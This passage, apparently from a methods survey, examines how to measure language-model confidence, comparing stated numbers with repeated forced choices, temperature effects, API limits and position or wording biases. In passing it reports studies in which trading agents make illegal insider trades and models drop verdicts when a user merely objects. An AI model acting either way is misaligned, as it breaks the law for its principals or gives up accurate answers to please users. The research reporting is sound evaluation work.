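Stated confidence at first looks even more stable in results on mostly open models. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence only where the answers meant the same thing. On two sets of factual questions, it typically varied by one or two points out of 100.

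However, stated confidence also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence given to answers with different meanings. After allowing for variation among equivalent answers, the difference was only 3 points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. On the second set, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 61 points. A model that wrote 95 for everything would look perfectly robust to wording, so stability is reassuring only if confidence also varies with the content of the answer.

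Kim and Kang found a similar weakness in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They supplied an answer and let the model write only its probability. On trivia questions, changing a correct answer from an accepted alternative form to the standard one raised the average probability by 0.114. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056 across their datasets, and made no difference in 46% of cases. The form of an answer could therefore affect the stated probability more than its correctness did.

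The prompt also changed which confidence signal worked better in Kim and Kang's study. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average score of 0.702, which was higher than the score for token probability after a bare question but lower than the score for token probability after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better signal changed with the prompt by more than chance could easily explain. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" from the user's part of the conversation to the model's made little difference. Researchers who report only that they "asked for confidence" therefore leave out wording that could reverse their conclusion.

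### When the model computes the number

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might assess the answer as it writes it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran and colleagues, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model large enough to give a reasonable spread of confidence levels. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

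The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question on which Gemma's confidence was low into one on which it was high. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the activations carried information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

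They also cut connections inside the network to see where the final number came from. When they cut the direct connections from the question and answer to the position that produces the number, about 10% of the numbers changed, no more than in a control test. When they cut the connection from the line break, about 21% changed. This suggests that Gemma retrieved an assessment it had largely computed before it reached the request. Tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small also pointed to the line break. The researchers think the line break is the main route to the number, but not necessarily the only one.

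Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, much less than the activations at the line break did. They also altered the activations just before the answer, which help determine the answer's first token, and found no effect on the stated confidence.

A stated number and a choice frequency could therefore differ without either being a mistake. How often a model picks A depends on activations before it writes the letter, while the number can depend on a further assessment after writing it. A model could pick A in only 7 trials out of 10 and still rate A highly each time it appears. It could also pick A almost every time and then give it a low rating, if the later assessment finds a problem that did not affect the choice. However, these experiments all included an answer in the prompt. When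 an evaluator asks about river A before the model has chosen, there is no completed answer to assess, and the number may come from a different process.

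## What temperature zero settles and what it leaves open

Evaluators often ask for the confidence number at temperature zero, as Wei He and Cacioli did. The model then takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should produce the same number each time. One request per item is enough, and another researcher can repeat the measurement and expect the same result. (The forced choices are different, since their frequency is informative only if they can vary from trial to trial.)

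A single reply at temperature zero does not show what other numbers the model might have written. The reply can still change between calls, and many current models do not let the evaluator set the temperature.

### The most probable number and the average

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model would rate river A at 95 with probability 0.45, at 70 with probability 0.35 and at 40 with probability 0.20. Temperature zero reports 95. The mean is much lower:

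$$0.45 \times 95 + 0.35 \times 70 + 0.20 \times 40 = 75.25$$

So the evaluator records 95, although the model would write a lower number in 55% of samples.

The choice between these two statistics can change the order of the items. Suppose that on a second item the model writes 90 with probability 0.9 and 85 with probability 0.1. Temperature zero gives 90, which ranks this item below the rivers item, but the mean is 89.5, which ranks it well above. A rank correlation with choice frequency could therefore depend on which statistic the evaluator used.

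The most probable number can also jump when the probabilities change only slightly. If a small rewording moved 0.06 of the probability from 95 to 70, their probabilities would become 0.39 and 0.41. The reply at temperature zero would drop from 95 to 70, while the mean would fall only from 75.25 to 73.75.

The mean isn't necessarily the model's real confidence, because it changes with the temperature. At $T = 0.5$, the three probabilities become about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and the mean rises to 80.6. The mean also doesn't show why the numbers differ. The model might be unsure about the rivers, or it might sometimes read the question differently.

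Temperature zero guarantees the most probable number only when the whole number is one token. Suppose a model writes each digit as a separate token, and would write 95 with probability 0.40, 85 with 0.35 and 80 with 0.25. The first digit is 8 with probability 0.60, so at temperature zero the model starts with 8 and ends up with 85, even though 95 is the most probable number.

### How few numbers models use

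*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this affects stated confidence. In it, the open model Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted texts into categories and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at temperature zero. Two of the four datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews, one covered the topics of questions, and one covered the relevance of products to a search.

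On 872 film reviews, Qwen gave only eight different confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers were 95. It never used more than 12 different values on any dataset. On average, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen's answers and 96% of Claude's. Letting the models reason first reduced these shares only to 89% and 90%, and using a scale from 0 to 9 raised them to 99%.

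With so few confidence values, an evaluator has little choice about where to separate confident from unconfident answers. If the evaluator sets aside the 23.6% of film reviews on which Qwen is least confident, Qwen is right on 97.9% of the rest. To get at least 98%, the evaluator has to set aside 39.7%, because no confidence value lies between the two cut-offs. The 98% target slightly exaggerates the problem, since 97.9% misses it by about one wrong answer, but a jump of 16 percentage points in the share of reviews set aside is still large.

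Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer distinctions from the token probabilities. When Qwen writes 95, it has also assigned probabilities to other digits in each position. Their method replaces each written digit with its average over those probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,(10\,t_k + u_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the probability that the tens digit is $k$, and $u_k$ is the probability that the units digit is $k$. In the river example, the tens digit is 9, 7 or 4 with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which contributes 73 to the score. The units digit should contribute 2.25 on average, since only 95 ends in 5. But the model has already written 9 when it computes the units digit, so it gives 5 a probability of 1, and the formula returns 78 instead of 75.25. The researchers accept this kind of error because a normal request returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote, and the tens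 digit affects the score far more. The formula also assumes a two-digit number. If the model was close to writing 100, the leading 1 would count as 10 and lower the score.

The weighted version took at least 630 different values on every dataset and as many as 2,227 on one. Its rank correlation with the stated numbers averaged 0.89. Much of the difference from 1 may come from ties. If half of the items share the number 95 and the weighted version ranks them, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.94, even if the two versions never put any two items in opposite orders. The weighted scores therefore seem mostly to break ties among the stated numbers, with some real reversals.

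| Qwen3-32B, average of four datasets | Share of answers with the five most common values | Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 92% | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Number weighted by digit probabilities | 1% | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four stated numbers | 45% | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Asking for a confidence score as well as the category uses more tokens than asking for the category alone. The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the evaluator sets aside more of the least confident ones. Random confidence scores gave an area under this curve of 0.652. Digit weighting improved the area under the curve by 2.3 points, but hardly improved the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. It mainly separates tied answers, and it orders them only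 slightly better than chance.

The area under the curve depends on how researchers draw it. Many join the points with straight lines, which credits a method with cut-offs that do not exist. A stepped curve counts only the cut-offs that do. This choice changed the ranking of the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared on Qwen. The method that measures how often the model gave the same category in four calls ranked first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). A published comparison of stated confidence with repeated choices can therefore favour either one, depending on how the curve is drawn.

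### What an evaluator with only text can do

Digit weighting requires the probabilities of digits that the model did not write, so it is not a black-box method. It may not work even on models that return some token probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they wrote, but that requests for two or more candidates failed with a server error.

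The black-box alternative is to ask for the number several times at a temperature above zero and average the answers. In the table above, the mean of four numbers at $T = 1$ did about as well as digit weighting, at four times the cost. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 0.691 to 0.705 and raised the cost from 1.9 to 7.4. But the prompt asked for the category and the number together, so the four numbers may not all refer to the same category. Asking about a fixed option, as in the river prompt, avoids this problem.

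Four replies may be too few to estimate the mean well. The numbers in the river example have a standard deviation of 20.8, so the mean of $n$ replies has a standard error of $20.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 10 points for four replies, 7 for ten and 4 for twenty-five. An item on which the model almost always writes 90 needs far fewer replies, so it would be sensible to start with a few per item and add more where they disagree.

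If an evaluator already requests ten forced choices per item, asking for the number ten times instead of once raises the total from 11 requests to 20 and shows how much the number varies. An item on which the model wrote 75 ten times would have the same average as the rivers item, even though the model behaves very differently on the two.

### Why calls at temperature zero can differ

Taking the most probable token would always give the same reply if the logits were identical each time, but they may not be. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

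These errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. If 95 had a probability of 0.401 and 70 had 0.399, a tiny error could change which one is chosen. A long reply has many chances for this to happen, and once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text.

Routing can have a similar effect. A provider may send two identical requests to different hardware or software. Some models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and in some implementations the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a token reaches. The provider may also update the model without changing its name. Using a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 reduces this risk but doesn't prevent the numerical effects.

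In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested a scenario in which a model working as a trading agent can break the law by trading on inside information. They ran it 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs and Qwen3 235B in 1.7%. Temperature zero therefore did not guarantee the same reply every time, since both figures would then have been 0% or 100%.

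They also repeated sets of 300 runs six times and found that the rates moved by 3 to 10 percentage points, no less at temperature zero than at higher temperatures. Chance alone could explain much of this movement. It would typically put about 7 points between the highest and lowest of six such sets if the true rate were 30%, and about 3 points if it were 5.3%. The fact that replies varied at all at temperature zero is stronger evidence than the movement in the rates.

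The study does not identify the cause. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, so routing may have contributed. The agent also had to produce an action, probably with some text before it, which leaves more room for differences than a two-digit reply. We should expect a bare confidence number to be more stable than these decisions, but an evaluator can check this by repeating only a few dozen items.

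Three calls per item is a common number, but it detects only the larger instabilities. A model that gives the minority answer 5.3% of the time will give the same answer in all three calls about 85% of the time. The same limit applies to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), in which five models answered 100 moral dilemmas three times each with reasoning on, and three times each with it off or at its lowest setting. The yes-or-no verdict changed across the three calls on 0 to 7 of the dilemmas, depending on the model and setting, and the model's label for its ethical framework, such as utilitarian, changed on 4 to 22.

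Madur used temperature zero for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran at their defaults, at least partly because Anthropic does not allow temperature zero when Claude uses extended thinking. The ranges cover all ten combinations of model and setting, so they do not show how much of the variation occurred at temperature zero. Each reply also included a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but these counts cover only the verdict and the framework.

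### Which models accept a temperature

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject a temperature setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. A developer who tried 0.2 on GPT-5 got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported" and posted it in the forum thread *Gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, and gpt-5-nano now available in the API*. The chat variant that accepts a temperature setting, gpt-5-chat-latest, does not reason, according to a table users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

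Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when the developer sets reasoning effort to "none", and OpenAI has kept this rule for GPT-6. An evaluator can therefore still use temperature zero on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the models that always reason.

Anthropic used to let developers change the temperature but has since removed that option. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top_p, which excludes unlikely tokens, but not both. By Claude Opus 4.7, any value except the default produced an error.

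| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Error |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Accepted |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Accepted only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported, as reasoning is always on |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (retired) | Accepted, but not together with top_p |
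| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Error if changed from the default |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ignored when called through OpenRouter |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Madur's requests at zero went through |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.6 Flash and later | Ignored |

An error is easier to deal with than a setting that has no effect. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that the model no longer supports temperature and that any value will be ignored. An evaluator could send 0, receive a normal reply and report the result as measured at temperature zero when it was not.

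Something like this may have happened in published work. Libert and colleagues list GPT-5 at all eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and Wei He reports GPT-5's scores for the pictures of idioms at temperature 0. Both studies may have used the chat variant, or an intermediate service may have dropped the temperature setting. If the setting was dropped, each of GPT-5's scores in Wei He's study is a single draw at the default temperature, and random variation probably lowered the correlation between those scores and GPT-5's choices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did accept temperature 0, so this doubt does not apply to its scores.

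An evaluator can check whether the temperature setting has any effect by asking the model twenty times, at temperature zero, to name any whole number from 1 to 1,000. If nearly all the replies are the same, the evaluator has to repeat the test at $T = 1$, because models give some numbers more often than others and the replies might match even if the setting had no effect. If the replies vary widely at zero, the setting probably has no effect, or the model is reasoning before it replies.

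### Randomness before the number

When a model reasons first, the number depends on what the reasoning happened to contain. With $r$ for a possible course of reasoning and $n$ for the number, the probability of $n$ is

$$P(n) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(n \mid r)$$

In the river example, the model might recall the correct lengths in 45% of its attempts and then write 95. In 35% it might recall only one length and write 70, and in 20% it might confuse A with a tributary and write 40. Each line of reasoning leads to only one number, so picking the most probable final token would make no difference. All the variation comes from the reasoning, which the evaluator often cannot see.

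Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report consistent results in *VERDI*. They had GPT-4.1 mini check claims against documents by writing an analysis and then giving a verdict. At least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, although many verdicts were wrong. They attribute these high probabilities to the structured format of the replies, but an analysis that has already reached a conclusion would also make the verdict token easy to predict. Digit weighting could fail for the same reason if the model reasons before it states a number, because one digit might get almost all the probability.

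Models vary widely in how much they reason before replying. With reasoning turned on in Madur's study, the average per call was 33 reasoning tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, though the providers' reasoning settings are not comparable. Some models also do not allow reasoning to be switched off completely. The lowest setting on Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer that setting.

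Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more stable than an immediate guess. A model that works out the lengths correctly every time could reach 95 by many different routes. With an open model, researchers can branch the reasoning at chosen points to see where the number settles. If a closed model always reasons, the evaluator can only repeat the whole request at the provider's default settings and record how much the numbers vary.

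## Choice frequency: what repeated forced choices measure

At temperature zero, ten forced choices reveal little more than one, so an evaluator has to measure a choice frequency at a higher setting.

### The procedure

For the river item, the evaluator sends the forced-choice question $k$ times, each time in a new conversation and at a temperature above zero. The evaluator swaps the order of the two rivers in half of the trials, so the river labelled A in one half is labelled B in the other. The evaluator decides beforehand how to treat replies that name neither river, then counts how often the model picks each river, not each letter.

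The new conversation matters because, as *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) warns, a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect by having models work through a long arithmetic procedure and say whether the result was above a threshold, then asking again with the first answer still in view. On the longest versions, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed their answers at most 1.1% of the time, although a fresh attempt would have disagreed with the first one 27% to 41% of the time. Ten trials in one conversation would therefore have given almost unanimous answers.

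Replies that name neither option can also distort the count. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs. It gave 22 invalid replies in the first, 94 in the second and 142 in the published run of 500 trials, and GPT-4's share of the valid choices was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70 respectively. A frequency based only on valid replies may therefore depend on which trials failed.

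Huang and Zhang leave invalid replies out of the count, then check whether the result holds when they count all of them as one option or all as the other. If the model picks A six times, picks B twice and refuses twice, the frequency of A is 6/8, or 0.75. Counting both refusals as B gives 0.6, and counting both as A gives 0.8. An item that the model usually refuses is better left out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) leaves out two of twenty moral dilemmas, both about a vet, which drew most of the refusals from ten frontier models.

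### Preference strength and temperature

Suppose the model answers immediately and gives appreciable probability only to the letters A and B. Let $d$ be the gap between their logits, $z_A - z_B$, and call it the preference strength. The softmax then becomes

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A/T}}{e^{z_A/T} + e^{z_B/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

When $d$ is zero, the model picks A half the time, and when $d$ is positive, it picks A more often than B. The toy item's rate of 0.7 at $T = 1$ corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.85. The table gives the probability of picking A for three other items.

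| Preference strength | $T = 2$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.5$ | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| $d = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| $d = 3$ | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

Temperature changes these rates but not the order of the items. The same would hold under any rule that makes the chance of picking A rise with $d$.

However, ten trials often cannot recover that order. At $T = 0.1$, even the weakest of the three preferences produces A in all ten trials in 94% of runs, so all three items usually tie. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of a unanimous result for the strongest preference from 62% to 13%. This makes that preference easier to distinguish from stronger ones, but the higher temperature also pushes the choice rates for weak preferences towards 0.5.

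Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, used ten samples at $T = 1$ to estimate probabilities that were not available from commercial models. There is good evidence that this method works when the model cannot reason first. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, forced a forecasting model to answer immediately and found a correlation of 0.982 between its sampled answers and its token probabilities, which they could read.

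The preference strength $d$ is a gap between logits, and its relation to stated preferences can differ greatly between models. Huang had models rate the acceptability of two courses of action and, in separate requests, choose a verdict. Huang then fitted the same curve to the choices, replacing $d$ with the difference between the ratings (from -1 to 1) and $T$ with a width $s$. Every request ran at temperature 1, yet $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models and reasoning settings. For a rating difference of 0.2, the curve gives a choice rate of 0.999 at the smallest width and 0.55 at the largest. Some of the fits are uncertain, but the range is wide enough that a choice frequency of 1 from one model and 0.6 from another would not show that the first model has the stronger stated preference.

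### When the model reasons before it chooses

If the model reasons before choosing, the temperature can affect which option it favours. Suppose the model begins with one of three words. One has probability 0.4 and always leads to A, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to B. At $T = 1$ the model picks A in 40% of trials. At $T = 0.25$ each word's probability becomes proportional to the fourth power of its original value, so the share of A rises to 61%, and at $T = 0$ it is 100%.

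On a second item, the model has only two possible first words, one with probability 0.45 that leads to A and one with probability 0.55 that leads to B. Its share of A falls from 45% at $T = 1$ to 31% at $T = 0.25$. Lowering the temperature therefore reverses both the model's usual choice on the first item and the order of the two items when ranked by share of A.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that this happens because temperature rescales the probabilities of the next tokens without regard to the answers they lead to. The model can pick the single most probable opening even when the alternatives together usually lead to the other answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature is not equivalent to making the most probable complete texts more probable, and gives a case where the two methods favour different first tokens.

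*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that temperature changed both how cautious small open models were and how well their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The preregistered hypothesis was that only caution would change. Temperature also changed the answers, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% at $T = 0.1$ to 33.6% at $T = 2$. These were free answers, not forced choices, but temperature can affect a forced choice in the same way if the model reasons before choosing.

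Sarfati and colleagues measured how temperature affects agreement and stated confidence in the same replies. Their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model answered 296 questions about news events ten times at each of ten temperatures, for 29,600 answers in all. The model reasoned before each answer and gave a probability that the answer was right. Agreement is the share of a question's ten answers at one temperature that have the most common meaning.

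| | $T = 0.2$ | Up to about $T = 1.6$ | $T = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 66% | Falls steadily | 30% |
| Mean stated confidence | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Accuracy | About 37% | 36% to 38% | 33% |

The model's answers became much less consistent, while its average confidence hardly changed. As with the toy item, an evaluator could make average consistency match average confidence by choosing a suitable temperature. The averages do not show whether the ranking of questions by agreement changed, and the same questions may have had the most agreement at every temperature.

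Reasoning can also make choices more uniform. When Sarfati and colleagues compared immediate answers with reasoned ones on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions in the main test. Reasoning increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely on about two thirds of questions. So a model that picks A in 7 out of 10 trials without reasoning might pick it in 9 or 10 with reasoning, even if the reasoning adds no new information about the rivers.

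### How many trials an evaluator needs

If the trials are independent and the model picks A with a constant probability $p$, the observed frequency has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and ten trials, this is 0.145, so an observed frequency of 0.5 or 0.9 would be unremarkable. Solving for $k$ gives the number of trials needed for a chosen standard error:

| Standard error | True rate 0.5 | True rate 0.7 | True rate 0.9 |
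|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 84 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 525 | 225 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. An evaluator needs 8,400 requests to get a standard error of 0.05 on each of 100 items like the toy item, compared with 1,000 requests for ten trials per item.

Items with similar choice rates are hard to rank from only ten trials each. If the model picks A 70% of the time on one item and 60% of the time on another, ten trials of each put the items in the right order in 60% of runs, tie them in 17%, and put them in the wrong order in 24%. With 100 trials of each, the order is right in about 92% of runs. These errors tend to lower the rank correlation between choice frequency and stated confidence.

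A unanimous result in a small sample doesn't show that a model would always make the same choice. A model that picks A 90% of the time will pick it ten times out of ten in 35% of runs. Huang and Zhang, who drew 21 answers per item, note that 21 identical answers are compatible with the model giving a different answer up to 13% of the time, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. The same calculation gives a limit of 26% for ten identical answers, and it takes 59 to bring the limit below 5%.

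Unanimity is also common. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge whether the narrator of a short account had acted wrongly, using each provider's default temperature. Each model gave 21 answers per account, and all 21 agreed for between 175 and 223 of the 240 accounts, depending on the model. With only ten trials per account, most accounts would be tied at a choice frequency of 0 or 1.

The formula gives a minimum error, because the rate may change between runs. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, GPT-3.5 picked whichever film summary came first in 11% of choices in one run and 49% in another on the same day with the same pairs. With hundreds of trials, sampling error could not explain this difference. It therefore makes sense to collect the trials in several batches and compare the batches before pooling them.

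### Order, labels and answer words

A model can answer consistently because it prefers an option's position or label. Across the 27 runs for which Żatuchin had records of option order, models chose the first option between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items, meaning that the model chose the same position before and after the two texts were swapped. The runs used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

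Newer models seem less affected by option order on average. In *PerSo* (2026), fifteen models chose between two persuaders who appeared in random order. Twelve picked the first one 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the second one 60% to 65.5% of the time. An overall rate near 50% doesn't rule out order effects on individual items, because a model could favour the first option on some items and the second on others.

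Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions in multiple-choice questions. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2, whose gap was 20.8 points on Chinese versions of the questions. These figures probably understate the effect on hard choices, because strong models can answer most of the questions, and Huang found that biases in the form of the answer matter most when a model is nearly evenly split between the options.

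The preference-strength model can include this bias. Let $m$ be the pull towards the first option, in the same units as $d$. The probability of picking the river first labelled A is then

$$p_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+m)/T}}, \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-m)/T}}$$

depending on where that river appears. With $d = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $T = 1$, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.38. Their average is 0.60, close to the unbiased 0.62. With $m = 4$ they are 0.99 and 0.03, and the average is 0.51. Swapping the order thus removes the advantage of the first place but pulls the frequency towards 0.5.

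If $m$ is the same on every item, the averages still rise with $d$. If $m$ varies, the averages can rank items wrongly. An item with $d = 2$ and $m = 4$ averages 0.56, while an item with $d = 0.5$ and no bias averages 0.62. An evaluator should therefore record the two orders separately, since 7 choices out of 10 could come from 5 out of 5 in one order and 2 out of 5 in the other, or from 4 and 3. Under this model, averaging the log-odds of the two frequencies instead of the frequencies recovers $d/T$ exactly with enough trials. With five trials per order, one of the frequencies is often 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite.

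Researchers disagree about the direction of such biases, and many find that an option's letter matters more than its position. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. Swapping the two names addresses both biases, because the river that was first and labelled A becomes second and labelled B.

Yes-or-no questions add a preference for an answer word, which can be much stronger than the effect of answer order. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and varied which answer word came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, was 70 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". It was 21 points less likely to choose it when the matching answer came first. These estimates come from fewer usable replies than planned,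 but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that an earlier generation of models tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

Replacing the words with neutral letters is not always enough. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no preference for either word, but with the letters A and B it still leaned towards the option that meant "yes" by 42 points. The lean was much smaller, and no longer clearly different from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". A question like "Which river is longer?" avoids the problem because neither answer means "yes".

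### Habits and indifference

Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove a bias that depends on their content. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. These frequencies mostly measure a shared preference for the way models write, rather than opinions about the products. Similarly, a model asked which of two rivers is longer might name the more famous one every time and be perfectly consistent without having any information about their lengths.

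A unanimous choice may not be hard to change, either. In all 21 of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5 said it was acceptable to pour water on a man's open wound to remove bacteria. When Huang and Zhang showed the model one of those answers followed by the user message "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", it changed its verdict. Across all the items where Sonnet 5 had been unanimous, this message raised the share of changed verdicts by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

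Even so, choice frequency carries information about how firm a preference is. Across ten models, the same line had an effect about 40 points larger on items where answers had been split than on unanimous ones. This evidence is more direct than the logistic formula because Huang and Zhang measured firmness separately from frequency.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference the model would not otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on pairs of values such as privacy and security. The researchers asked which value should generally take priority, and let the models answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The models chose one of these neutral options in 48.2% to 100% of cases. When given the same options for concrete dilemmas, some small Mistral models chose a neutral one almost every time.

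The questions partly explain these high rates. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy should outrank security, but not to which of two rivers is longer. The study also used temperature zero, so its rates describe variation across pairs and wordings, not across repeated trials. But the neutral options clearly removed weak preferences that a forced choice would have counted. The researchers ranked the values by how often each model preferred them in abstract questions and compared this ranking with the model's forced choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking.

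Forced choices do not show how a model breaks ties. An indifferent model that chooses at random picks each option about 5 times out of 10, while one that always defaults to the same familiar name picks it 10 times out of 10. A separate set of trials with a neutral option can help tell indifference from preference. If the model picks A in all ten forced trials but answers "equal" in most trials that allow it, the unanimous result is weak evidence of a strong preference. The neutral option should not replace the forced choice, because a model that is neutral on nearly every item leaves too few choices to produce a ranking.

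### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Ten trials of one prompt measure how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Gu and colleagues instead wrote ten paraphrases of each general question and counted how often the model chose each answer across them. A frequency of 0.5 across paraphrases could mean that the model is equally likely to choose either answer under every wording, or that it always picks A under five wordings and always picks B under the other five. Repeating any single prompt would never reveal the second pattern.

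Huang's ratings of the moral dilemmas suggest that wording can matter far more than repetition. Each model rated the same actions under 24 equivalent forms of the question, which differed in wording, in the length and direction of the scale, and in which of the two actions they asked about. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for about 10% of the variation across forms, and differences between the forms accounted for the other 90%. In 40% of cases, the repeated ratings were identical even at temperature 1. The models gave ratings rather than forced choices, and the forms changed more than the wording, so the split could be different for the rivers.

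The effect on precision is easy to calculate. Suppose the evaluator uses $w$ wordings with $n$ trials each, and the model's rate of picking A under wording $j$ is $p_j$. If these rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across possible wordings, the average frequency has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{w} + \frac{\overline{p_j(1-p_j)}}{wn}}$$

where the bar means the average over wordings. With an average rate of 0.7 and $\tau = 0.2$, fifty trials of one wording give a standard error of 0.21 as an estimate of the rate across wordings. Five trials of each of ten wordings also take fifty requests, but reduce the error to 0.09. More repetitions of a single prompt can never bring it below 0.2.

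An evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves under one particular prompt should still repeat that prompt. One who wants to know the model's view of the rivers should vary the wording and use the same set of wordings when asking for the confidence number.

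## What a rank correlation between the two signals shows and hides

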